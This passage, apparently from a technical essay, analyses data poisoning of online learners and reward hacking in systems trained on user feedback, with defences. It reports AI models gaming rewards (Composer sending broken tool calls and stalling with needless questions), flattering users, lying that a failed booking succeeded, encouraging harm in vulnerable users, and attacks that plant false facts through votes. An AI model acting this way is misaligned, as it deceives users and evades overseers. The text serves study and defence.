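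Now suppose that the detector has a fixed window, so it drops an old point whenever it adds a new one. In the simplest version, it gives every new point a weight of 1/n, however many it has seen. D then rises by 1/n each time, and after i attack points

D = i/n

With n = 1,000, an attacker needs about 19,086 points to move the centre by three radii if the detector keeps all past data, but only 3,000 if it keeps a fixed window of recent data.

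Kloft and Laskov found that the choice of which old point to drop makes little difference. Dropping a random point gives D = i/n on average, and dropping the oldest is no safer. Dropping the old point most similar to the new one keeps more variety in the window, but in simulations D still rose linearly, and when each point had many dimensions it rose faster than under the simplest rule.

The detector with unlimited memory is hard to move because it has almost stopped learning. Once it has averaged a million requests, the next one moves the centre by only a millionth of the distance between them, whoever sent it. If a company redesigns its website and honest requests change, this detector will be slow to adjust. A fixed window lets the detector adjust faster, but an attacker then needs far fewer requests to move it a long way.

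### Limiting the attacker's share

So far, the attacker has supplied all the new data. On a busy website, honest requests keep arriving and pull the centre back. Suppose that each new point comes from the attacker with probability ν and that the detector has a fixed window. An attack point raises D by 1/n. An honest point lies, on average, at the original centre, so it lowers D by D/n. Writing E(D) for the average value of D, and now letting i count all new points, honest ones included,

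E(D(i+1)) = E(D(i)) + [ν − (1 − ν)E(D(i))]/n

The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)E(D), which gives

E(D) = ν/(1 − ν)

Starting from zero, the expected shift approaches this limit but never exceeds it, however long the attack lasts. The limit is the ratio of attack points to honest points, so if attackers supply 5 per cent of the data, it is 5/95, or about 0.053.

The limit does not depend on the window size n. A shorter window lets the attacker reach the limit sooner and makes the centre fluctuate more. Capping the attacker's share therefore protects the detector without making it slow to adapt. The table compares the two approaches for a detector with n = 1,000.

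| Shift the attacker needs (D) | Attack points, unlimited memory | Attack points, fixed window | Share needed if honest data keep arriving, fixed window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 | 15% |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 | 75% |

For small shifts, unlimited memory hardly helps, but a cap on the attacker's share still does.

An operator can use the ratio to roughly estimate the shift. Suppose that a detector of this kind learns from 20,000 honest reports a day, and each account can contribute at most five. An attacker with 400 hijacked accounts can add 2,000 reports a day. The ratio is 0.1, so the expected shift stays below a tenth of the radius. The attacker would need another 400 accounts to double that limit.

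This is consistent with the SpamBayes result, where a 1 per cent share was enough to ruin the filter. The running-average detector ignores any point more than one radius from its centre, which limits the influence of each attack point. SpamBayes had no such limit, so a single email could change the scores of tens of thousands of words. Nelson and colleagues calculated that when attack emails made up about 2 per cent of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original emails combined. An operator should therefore measure an attacker's share by how much it can change the system, as well as by the number of messages.

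The bound also assumes that the honest data come from a source that doesn't change, centre on the detector's starting position and lie within its original radius. It further assumes that the detector accepts every honest point, however far the detector's centre has moved. Kloft and Laskov call this last assumption "rather artificial". As the centre moves, some honest points on the side away from the attack fall outside the radius, and the detector rejects them. Those points no longer pull the centre back, so the attacker can move it faster.

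Their solution is to watch for false alarms, which are alarms about honest requests. If the false-alarm rate rises above a limit α, the operator restores an earlier, safe version of the detector and temporarily stops it from learning. Under this rule, the expected shift stays below

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

If ν is 5 per cent and α is 0.5 per cent, this comes to 0.058, only slightly above the earlier figure of 0.053. To estimate the false-alarm rate reliably, Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, before the detector learns from them.

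A real change in honest traffic would also cause false alarms, so the rule would stop the detector from learning just when it most needed to adapt. An attacker might trigger the rule on purpose with junk requests, a type of attack that Kloft and Laskov mention but do not analyse. Somebody has to find out what caused the alarms before learning can resume.

### Tests on real web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested their results on 2,950 web requests recorded at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute. They generated 20 kinds of malicious request with Metasploit, a security-testing toolkit, and made them resemble normal requests except for their harmful content.

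When the attacker controlled all the new data and the window held 250 points, every attack succeeded with at most 35 per cent of that number. The attacks needed so few points because the malicious requests lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the detector's boundary. A shift of three radii is useful for comparing the formulas, but a real attacker may need a far smaller one.

When honest data kept arriving, the formula predicted that attackers would need to supply between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent of the traffic, depending on the malicious request. For a request with a predicted threshold of 15.2 per cent, a simulated attack failed with a 14 per cent share and succeeded with 16 per cent, so the formula was accurate in this case. By its estimate, keeping attackers to 5 per cent would have stopped all 20 kinds of request, though the easiest needed only 5.5 per cent.

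An attacker would find it expensive to generate 5 per cent of the traffic on a very popular website. But if a small company's site gets 1,000 requests a day, the attacker could reach that share with about 53 requests, which one laptop can send in seconds.

### Changing the labels

An attacker who can change other people's data is more dangerous than one who can only add to them. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, study an attacker who intercepts each batch of data and changes the labels. The learner follows the standard update rule and has already learned the right answers when the attack begins. The attacker wants it to learn a different set of answers, the target. For each batch, the attacker picks a number a and replaces each correct label y with

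(1 − a)y + ay*

where y* is the target label. At a = 0 the label stays the same, and at a = 1 the target label replaces it completely.

The attacker wants to bring the learner close to the target but also prefers small changes. The attack cost, C, is the weight they give to keeping the changes small, so a low C means a strong attack. Let d measure where the learner ends up, from 0 if it still gives the right answers to 1 if it has fully learned the target. For a simple linear model that learns from very large batches, the best possible attack leads to

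d = 1/(1 + C)

At C = 1, the learner moves halfway to the target.

In a yes-or-no task where the target is the opposite of every right answer, accuracy falls from 100 per cent to zero at C = 1, when the learner has been pushed halfway to the target (d = 0.5). The learner's weights end up at (1 − 2d) times the correct ones. While d is below 0.5, this factor is positive and every answer is still right, although the model's outputs shrink towards zero. Once d passes 0.5, the factor is negative and every answer is wrong. An operator who tracked only accuracy would get no warning of the drop, but one who also tracked the size of the outputs would see them shrink.

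Real models also had a critical attack strength, above which their accuracy collapsed. Margiotta and colleagues found this in all four image classifiers they attacked, which ranged from a basic statistical model to a large neural network in which only the last layer was still learning. The classifiers had to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, or cats from dogs.

Small batches are easier to attack. If the attacker plans only one step ahead, and P is the number of examples in each batch, the average result for the linear model is

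d = 1/(1 + C · P/(P + 2))

With C = 1, the learner moves 0.75 of the way to the target at a batch size of 1, 0.55 of the way at 10, and 0.5 in the limit of very large batches. The attacker can choose the best change for a single example, but must use the same value of a for every example in a larger batch.

Larger batches therefore help only against an attacker who has to treat every label in a batch alike. An attacker who can choose a separate value of *a* for each label gets *d* = 1/(1 + *C*/3), which is 0.75 at *C* = 1 regardless of batch size. Choosing the values separately takes more computing but is not otherwise difficult. The attacker also needs little foresight, because planning one step ahead worked almost as well as knowing all the future data.

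Data that the attacker can't touch offer better protection. If the attacker can change only a share ν of each batch, using one value of a for all of it, then

d = 1/(1 + C · P/(νP + 2))

With C = 1 and a share of 10 per cent, d is 0.23 for batches of 10 examples and 0.11 for batches of 100. An operator could supply the other 90 per cent from its own staff or long-standing customers. But the formula assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the clean data. An attacker who did could compensate by making bigger changes.

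These formulas are harder to use for an estimate than the one for the running average, because an operator can count suspicious accounts but can't observe C. The analysis also leaves out any defences the operator might have. Its main practical lesson is that a system can seem unharmed by a growing attack and then fail suddenly.

### Filtering the data

An operator can also check new data before the system learns from them. Nelson and colleagues tested a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. For each new email, it trains two small copies of the spam filter, one with the email and one without, and compares how well they sort 50 other emails. If the copy trained with the new email does too much worse, the real filter does not learn from that email.

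The defence caught every dictionary-attack email and rejected no ordinary spam. Each attack email caused the small filter to misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate emails on average, compared with at most 4.4 for ordinary spam. But the defence could not detect an attack on one particular message, because that message had not arrived yet and so was not among the 50 test emails. A second defence adjusted the scores at which the filter called an email spam or legitimate. The filter then stopped labelling legitimate email as spam, but it also labelled almost all real spam "unsure".

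*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) examines filters that are quicker to apply. The learner is a simple yes-or-no classifier that updates after every example, and the attacker knows exactly which examples the filter will accept.

The weakest filter rejects any example whose numbers are too large. Wang and colleagues prove that an attacker can always evade it with small examples that all push the learner toward the attacker's target. Getting ten times closer to that target takes only a fixed number of extra examples. A stricter limit slows the attacker but also rejects more legitimate data. Clipping, which shrinks large examples to the limit instead of rejecting them, is also vulnerable to small examples.

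The strongest filter, Slab, draws a line between the average "yes" example and the average "no" example. It rejects a new example if its position along this line is too far from the average for its label. When the limit is strict enough, every "yes" example that gets through lies on one side of zero along the line, and every "no" example that gets through lies on the other. Under the update rule, all of these examples push the weights the same way along the line, so the attacker can't reverse the classifier in that direction, however many examples they send.

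In tests on four real datasets, Slab could resist attacks while accepting 70 to 80 per cent of honest examples. It also performed best in a more realistic test, in which the attacker supplied 10 per cent of the examples and could not choose when they arrived. For most filters, accuracy was highest when the limit let through 70 or 90 per cent of the honest data. Stricter limits slowed learning from honest data too much.

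The results also depended on how hard the task was. On a breast cancer task with nine measurements per patient, honest examples quickly undid the poisoning. On film reviews, which the classifier saw as lists of 100 numbers, an attacker facing a weak filter caused more errors than the number of poisoned examples they sent. Wang and colleagues explain the difference with two invented tasks, each with one poisoned example for every ten honest ones:

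- **An easy task:** each honest example contains everything the classifier needs to know. The attacker can cause errors on at most 10 per cent of the honest examples.
- **A hard task:** there are 10,000 separate things to learn, and each honest example teaches only one of them. The attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million honest examples.

An attacker's share therefore means little until the operator knows how much the system learns from each honest example.

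Wang and colleagues set up the Slab filter with clean data that the attacker could not touch, then left it unchanged. If honest data change over the years, Slab will reject more and more of them, and the classifier will stop adapting. But if the operator updates Slab from live data, the attacker can poison it too. The tests covered only linear classifiers, so they don't show how well Slab would protect a neural network.

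Attackers can also redesign their data to get past a filter they know about. *TraceGuard* (2026) tested this with a filter for training data that pairs images with text. Changing the poisoned images to avoid detection made two kinds of attack succeed less than 10 per cent of the time, even without the filter. A third kind became harder to detect and stayed just as effective. An operator who tests a filter only against existing attacks is therefore likely to overestimate how well it works.

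### Models that adapt without labels

Some models keep learning without labels. In test-time adaptation, a model adjusts to new conditions, such as fog in front of a camera, using only the inputs it has to classify. It may recalculate the averages it uses to put a batch of inputs on a common scale, or change its weights to become more confident in its predictions, which nobody checks. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) notes that these methods can be effective and need little computation, which makes them attractive for personalising models for many users.

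Su and colleagues argue that early studies, which found that a few poisoned inputs could do serious damage, overstated the risk. One study let the attacker see the model's live weights and other users' inputs, and another let the attacker poison the model before it had started adapting. Under more realistic conditions, the adaptation methods resisted the existing attacks better.

Su and colleagues then designed a stronger attack that worked under the same conditions. The attacker trains a copy of the public model to imitate the live model's answers to the attacker's own queries, then uses that copy to design poisoned inputs. The attack did about as much damage as one designed with the live weights, so keeping the weights secret gave little protection.

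A more recent attack is also harder to notice. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) considers a service that classifies many customers' images in shared batches. The attacker picks a trigger, such as a sticker, that appears in some of the victims' photos, and submits slightly altered images of their own. When these end up in the same batch as a photo with the trigger, the model adapts and gives that photo the label the attacker wants. It still classifies most other photos almost normally.

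The attack made the model give triggered photos the attacker's label between 67 and 97 per cent of the time, and typically about 90 per cent, depending on the images, the trigger and the adaptation method. Without the attack, this happened less than 4 per cent of the time. An operator without correct labels can't measure accuracy directly, but could look for a sudden rise in one label. That check could easily miss this attack, which changed the overall mix of labels only about a fifth as much as an earlier type of attack did.

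Nguyen and Nguyen tried three existing defences:

- **Ignoring uncertain inputs.** This failed because the model was even more confident about the attacker's images than about ordinary ones.
- **Using medians instead of averages.** A few extreme inputs have less effect on a median, but the attack still succeeded about 80 per cent of the time.
- **Averaging the weights over many updates.** This cut the success rate to about 13 per cent. When the attacker blurred, cropped or flipped images while preparing the attack, it rose again to about 41 per cent.

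Averaging the weights works much as a long memory does in the running-average detector, by reducing the influence of each new batch. It also has the same drawback, because the model adapts more slowly when conditions really change.

This attack works only when the attacker's images share a batch with the victim's. A service could prevent that by adapting a separate copy of the model for each customer. But each copy would have less data to learn from, and an attacker could still get poisoned images into a customer's own inputs, for example by putting altered posters in view of the customer's cameras.

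## Choosing the feedback the system learns from

Users of a spam filter supply the right answer whenever they report a message. Few users of a chatbot or a coding assistant give such clear feedback. They accept a suggestion or delete it, press a thumbs-up button, complain, or leave. To train the system on this behaviour, an operator has to convert it into a reward signal, a number the system is trained to increase. How the operator does this matters as much as who supplies the data, because the system will learn anything that raises the number. Reward hacking means raising the number without doing what the operator meant it to measure.

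### From a keypress to a reward

The company Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The model runs every time someone types a character or moves the cursor, so it handles more than 400 million requests a day. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

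Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward in a simplified form. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the probability that the programmer will accept, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25 per cent. A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10 per cent chance loses 0.15, so the model does best by withholding the second suggestion. An operator can set any other threshold c by giving a reward of 1 − c for acceptance and −c for rejection.

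The usual update rule needs a right answer, y, and here there isn't one. Cursor uses a policy gradient method instead, which in its simplest form changes the weights by

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η · R · ∇log π(a | s)

Here s is the state of the programmer's code, a is the action the model took, π(a | s) is the probability the model assigned to that action, and R is the reward. A positive reward makes the same action more likely in similar situations, and a negative reward makes it less likely. The sign in front of η is now a plus because this update is meant to increase the reward, whereas the earlier one was meant to decrease the loss.

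The method works properly only on actions taken by the current version of the model. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to its users before it can collect data for the next step, which takes one and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

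Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of each suggestion, among other things. But a keypress records only the programmer's first impression. If the reward depends only on acceptance, an accepted suggestion with a hidden bug gets the same reward as a correct one.

### Composer's two reward hacks

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and makes edits across a project. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, dated March 2026 by Daily Dose of DS, a publisher of data science courses) describes how Cursor trains Composer on live use. Cursor's software records how users respond to Composer's work and converts billions of tokens from these interactions into rewards. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.) Cursor then updates the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it if it has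 not got noticeably worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in one day.

Cursor checked the results with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the outcomes. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 per cent. An edit the user keeps is better evidence of quality than a keypress, because the user has had more time to reject it.

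However, these results are less independent of the training than they look. According to Daily Dose of DS, Composer's reward is based on signals such as kept edits and dissatisfied messages. If so, the A/B test mainly shows that training improved the metrics it optimized. To find out whether the code improved, Cursor would need a measure not used in training, such as the number of bugs found a month later.

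Composer also found two ways to protect its reward without doing the work. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor's training process threw away any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to send a deliberately broken call when it was likely to fail at a task, so that the failure never counted against it.

A broken call could earn a better reward than a real attempt. Suppose, using invented numbers, that completing a task earns 1, failing earns −1, and Composer has a 20 per cent chance of success. Trying then earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns 0. Training never rewarded broken calls directly, but each recorded failure made a real attempt less likely. Because the probabilities of all the possible actions add up to 1, the alternatives became more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as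 negative examples. In this example, a broken call would then earn −1, and trying would be the better choice.

The second hack was harder to recognise because it looked like good behaviour. Composer was rewarded partly for the quality of its edits, and it learned to put off risky ones by asking the user a clarifying question, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But the reward never favoured an edit over another question, and without a correction Composer would have edited less and less. Cursor's staff saw the edit rate falling in their monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate held steady. They have not published the exact change.

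Both hacks came from giving inaction a reward of zero. Tab is supposed to stay silent when a suggestion would probably fail, so zero is the right reward for silence. But when someone asks Composer to repair a program, a needless question leaves the program broken, so the reward has to penalize such questions.

### Do real users make cheating harder?

In the Composer post, Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, since it can exploit any step between the user's behaviour and the final reward, but they argue that hacking is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulated task gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and will react when it isn't, so each attempted hack becomes a bug report that Cursor can use to improve its training.

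Simulated training has the same problem. In May 2026 Cursor described Composer 2.5, which it had trained on 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it. The program's tests determine the reward. Cursor found that creating such tasks at scale can lead to unexpected reward hacking.

The two hacks in live training are weaker evidence for what users contribute. Cursor's staff discovered the needless questions by watching the edit rate, and Jackson and colleagues do not report that users' complaints exposed either hack. As they acknowledge, their argument also requires the reward to capture what users want. Users' reactions can correct only faults that users notice and dislike. A programmer will notice and dislike a crash, at least when it comes soon after the edit, but someone asking for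 advice about a quarrel may neither notice nor dislike a fault in the answer.

### When users approve of the fault

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Sycophancy is the usual name for pleasing people by agreeing with them.

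The update combined several changes, involving memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that the votes probably made the shift larger, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not measure how much of the problem came from the votes rather than the other changes.

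To see how an extra signal can have this effect, suppose an operator scores each answer as (1 − w) times a careful grader's score plus w times the users' approval.

| Answer | Grader's score | Users' approval | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 − 0.3w |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 + 0.3w |

The two totals are equal when w is one third. At w = 0.3 the candid answer scores slightly higher, 0.71 to 0.69. At w = 0.4 the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, although neither the grader nor the users have changed their opinions. An operator could therefore raise the weight on users' votes several times without seeing much harm, and then find that the next small increase makes flattery the better strategy.

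This was periodic retraining, not online learning, so OpenAI's staff had a chance to stop the update. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the model did well on the standard tests, none of which specifically tracked sycophancy, and the people who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The A/B test could not act as a check on the votes, because both measured whether people enjoyed the answers. OpenAI began returning users to an earlier version on 28 April.

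Later experiments support the view that people reward this fault. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. It also describes three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more candid one. Afterwards, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot were about 25 per cent more convinced that they were right, and about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet across the experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted them more and were more inclined to use the same model again.

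It is unclear how much of this the participants noticed. Fortune (2026) reported that they rated the sycophantic and candid answers as about equally objective, so perhaps they could not tell that one chatbot was too agreeable. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford Report (2026), the university's news service, that users know models flatter them. His team was surprised that users don't realise how the flattery changes them. The difference hardly matters for an operator, since users will press thumbs-up whether they miss the flattery or enjoy it.

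### Training on heart reactions

Figures Meta published from a live service show how much an operator can lose by following its users' approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured approval by the heart emoji (a "Love Reaction") that people can attach to a message from the Meta AI chatbot. They chose it partly because new users who gave more hearts were more likely to be active a week or two later. They trained a separate model to predict whether an answer would receive a heart, then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on the predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

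| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart to close a pleasant conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version that weighted hearts most heavily learned to say goodbye even when the user wasn't leaving. When one user typed gibberish, it wished them a nice day and said goodbye again and again. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

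Users' reactions did not stop this. Only about 0.1 per cent of messages receive a heart, so a rise of 28 per cent means about 28 more hearts for every 100,000 messages. Han and colleagues labelled each message 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it hadn't, so a person who found the goodbye irritating looked the same in the data as one who never uses emojis. Refusals also suffered, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that turns them down, even when it is right to do so.

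Han and colleagues judged the middle version a reasonable compromise. They found it by training several versions with different weights and reading the chatbot's answers, which they say does not scale. An operator that updates its model every few hours would have little time to do this.

### Learning whom to manipulate

Flattery and needless goodbyes affect many users, so someone is likely to notice them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a fault that most users never see. They had language models play users who talk to a chatbot and give it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on those votes, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated this. The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with ordinary safety training.

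In one setting, simulated users asked for therapy-like advice about a harmful temptation, such as drug use. Most rewarded sensible answers, but a few rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. Even when only 2 per cent of users did this, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

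The honest majority could not prevent this, because the chatbot learned from their votes only how to treat people like them. Sensible advice for everyone displeases 2 per cent of users and encouragement for everyone displeases the other 98 per cent, so a chatbot earns the highest reward by telling the groups apart, which lets it please them all. Such a chatbot is also hard to catch. If an operator reads 100 random conversations, about two on average will be with the vulnerable group, and there is a 13 per cent chance that none will be. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not distinguish the trained chatbot from the original.

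In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when it admitted the failure, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. A real traveller would discover the problem at the airport, long after rating the chatbot.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed standard safety examples into the training data, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75 per cent of it. The examples did improve the chatbot's scores on some safety tests, which could give an operator false confidence. Second, they had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped. In the booking setting it stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for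 example by raising doubts about the weather.

Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to reward bad behaviour. In one setting, which they call unrealistic, a harmful choice always leads to a good experience. The results show what training can do if some users vote this way, but not how many real users do. Versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion weights also learned to behave harmfully, so the effect was not limited to one model.

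Cursor's claim therefore seems most plausible for work where people can check the result soon and have no reason to like a bad one. Much programming is like this, though a security flaw can stay hidden for years. The claim is much weaker for advice, companionship and any task an agent does out of the user's sight.

### Votes that people cast to mislead

In the cases so far, users gave honest reactions, but attackers can also use votes to poison a system's training. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on hidden backdoors in AI models, points out that an attacker could repeatedly prompt a system that learns from its users to give undesirable answers, then give each one a thumbs-up. The attacker would not need access to the developer's internal systems.

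*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a single ordinary user could plant false facts in this way. Such a user can write prompts and vote on the answers but can't write the answers. The attacker therefore has to word a request so that the model sometimes produces the false claim and sometimes the true one, and then approve only the false one. The answers have to vary because the attacker can't approve a claim the model never produces, and approving one it always produces would teach it nothing new. Training then strengthens the link between the subject and the false claim, which can persist when other people ask about the subject in the normal way.

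To find an upper limit, Hillel and colleagues began with a much more powerful attacker, who had privileged access and could put false question-and-answer pairs directly into the training data. These pairs made up 10 per cent of the 2,000 examples. The trained model then chose the false claim in 97 per cent of multiple-choice questions and produced it in 93 per cent of open ones. This result shows that training on votes can change what a model presents as fact, although many researchers had assumed that it mainly changes tone and style. The experiment does not show what an attacker without privileged access could do.

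The results for an ordinary user were more mixed. The poisoned examples again made up 10 per cent of 2,000.

| What the attacker tried to plant | Multiple-choice questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented animals | 51 to 65 per cent, up from 5 per cent | Almost no effect |
| False financial news | About 81 per cent, up from 34 per cent | Almost no effect |
| An insecure way of writing code | 53 per cent | 60 per cent |

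Most people ask a chatbot open questions, so the last column is the more realistic test. For invented facts and false news, the model went back to its answers from before the attack, even when 40 per cent of 5,000 examples were poisoned. In a preliminary experiment with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave the false answer 16 per cent of the time. Insecure code was much easier to plant. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is because the model could already write code using the insecure method, so the votes only had to make it do so more often. A user who copied such code could let an eavesdropper read their program's traffic.

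In the multiple-choice tests on false news, the number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false claim 73 per cent of the time. Honest data counteracted the attack on the running-average detector, but here the ordinary votes were about other subjects. Hillel and colleagues suspect that such votes do little to counteract the false claim, since a thumbs-up for a recipe teaches the model nothing about interest rates. An operator estimating an attacker's share should therefore count the votes on each subject separately.

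These percentages may not apply to a commercial chatbot. Hillel and colleagues trained small models, with 7 billion weights, and did not attack a live service, which might have safeguards they could not examine. When they gave a similar request to GPT-5, a much larger model, it produced the false answer 43 per cent of the time. This shows that an attacker can get a large model to make the false claim, but not that voting for that answer would change the model. They also report lower figures with a second training method, 11 per cent for multiple-choice questions and 5 per cent for open ones. The attack did not noticeably change the models' scores on a test of general knowledge, so an operator who relied on such a test would have no warning.

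### Waiting for the outcome

An operator can get more reliable feedback by asking for it later. A rating given at the end of a conversation depends on what the user expects to happen next, and the system has just influenced those expectations. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise shoppers choosing between three products whose features they could not fully see. They scored each outcome by its real value to the shopper. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scored 1.

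When Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, the ratings rose throughout training while the real value to shoppers fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that televisions had a feature they lacked. A second chatbot learned from ratings given after the rater had seen whether the purchase met the shopper's needs, and it said so when no product was suitable.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each use one of the two chatbots, and asked them for a rating before and after revealing the outcome.

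| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| People who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

An operator who collected only the first rating would have seen no meaningful difference between the two chatbots.

While the system waits for results, it keeps making the same mistakes. In his argument about low-stakes decisions, Christiano calls this delay k, measured in decisions, and the possible damage grows with it. For the system that makes 10,000 decisions a day, waiting a month for outcomes would raise k from about 10,000 to about 300,000.

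Liang and colleagues avoided the wait by having another model simulate what would happen after the purchase. The simulator can make mistakes, but as long as it doesn't see the conversation, the chatbot can't get a better rating by influencing the simulator's predictions. This worked for products with a fixed list of features. It would be harder to simulate how a medical treatment or a career decision turns out.

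Cursor expects to receive more delayed feedback as its agents take on longer tasks and users return only every few hours. Jackson and colleagues think this feedback will be rarer but clearer, because users will judge finished work.

### Graders the system can't win over

Operators can also pay people, or use other models, to judge a sample of answers. Williams and colleagues point out that these graders have an advantage over users even if they are equally easy to fool. A chatbot gets a lot of information about the user it is talking to, and that same user rates its answers. It usually has no information about an outside grader, so it can learn tricks that work on graders in general but can't target the gullible ones.

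A fixed grader still gives the system a fixed target. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tests a grader that changes during training. Periodically, a language model reads the system's recent answers, looks for bad habits that the reward seems to encourage, and writes a penalty for each one. A judge then applies the penalties to every new answer. In tests on clinical counselling and creative writing, training without penalties kept raising the reward but eventually lowered scores on outside benchmarks. With the penalties, training could continue for longer and produced better results.

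Expert judgement costs more than votes, but an operator may not need much of it. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a cheap grader supplies most of the rewards, and a trusted expert (another model in the experiments) periodically scores a small number of answers. If the expert's scores start to fall while the cheap grader's keep rising, the operator knows training has gone too far.

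How an operator combines the graders also matters. In a weighted sum, enough approval from users can make up for a poor score from an expert, which is how flattery won in the earlier example. Han and colleagues suggest a stricter rule for future work, which counts hearts only if the answer is already helpful enough. If the earlier example had required a grader's score of at least 0.7, the flattering answer would not have qualified, however much users liked it. The rule still depends on the quality of the grader, as the chatbot that talked travellers out of their trips showed.

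### Limiting and sampling the votes

Later ratings and better graders will not stop an attacker who controls much of the remaining feedback. Capping each account's contribution limits an attacker's share, as it does for the running-average detector. For votes, the operator must calculate that share from the number of votes on a subject, which may be far smaller than the number of messages. If a service handles a million messages a day and 0.1 per cent of them receive a heart, it collects about 1,000 hearts. An attacker with 100 accounts that each give one heart a day then supplies 9 per cent of all hearts, and probably nearly all of those on an obscure subject.

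Limiting how much feedback each user can contribute does not prevent faults that honest users reward. People who liked the flattering GPT-4o did not need second accounts to reward it, and the vulnerable users in the therapy setting would each have stayed within any reasonable limit.

The operator can also train on a random sample of votes, so that nobody knows which ones will count. Suppose an attacker needs 100 poisoned votes to have a serious effect, the number that worked in one of the multiple-choice tests, and each account can cast five votes a week. If the operator uses every vote, the attacker needs 20 accounts to succeed within a week. If the operator uses a random 5 per cent, the attacker needs about 400. Hillel and colleagues did not test this defence, so these figures are only an estimate. Sampling does not change the attacker's share of the votes, so it helps only to the extent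 that the attack depends on the number of poisoned votes rather than their share. It also discards 95 per cent of the honest votes, and an attacker with 20 accounts could still get about 100 votes into the training data in 20 weeks.

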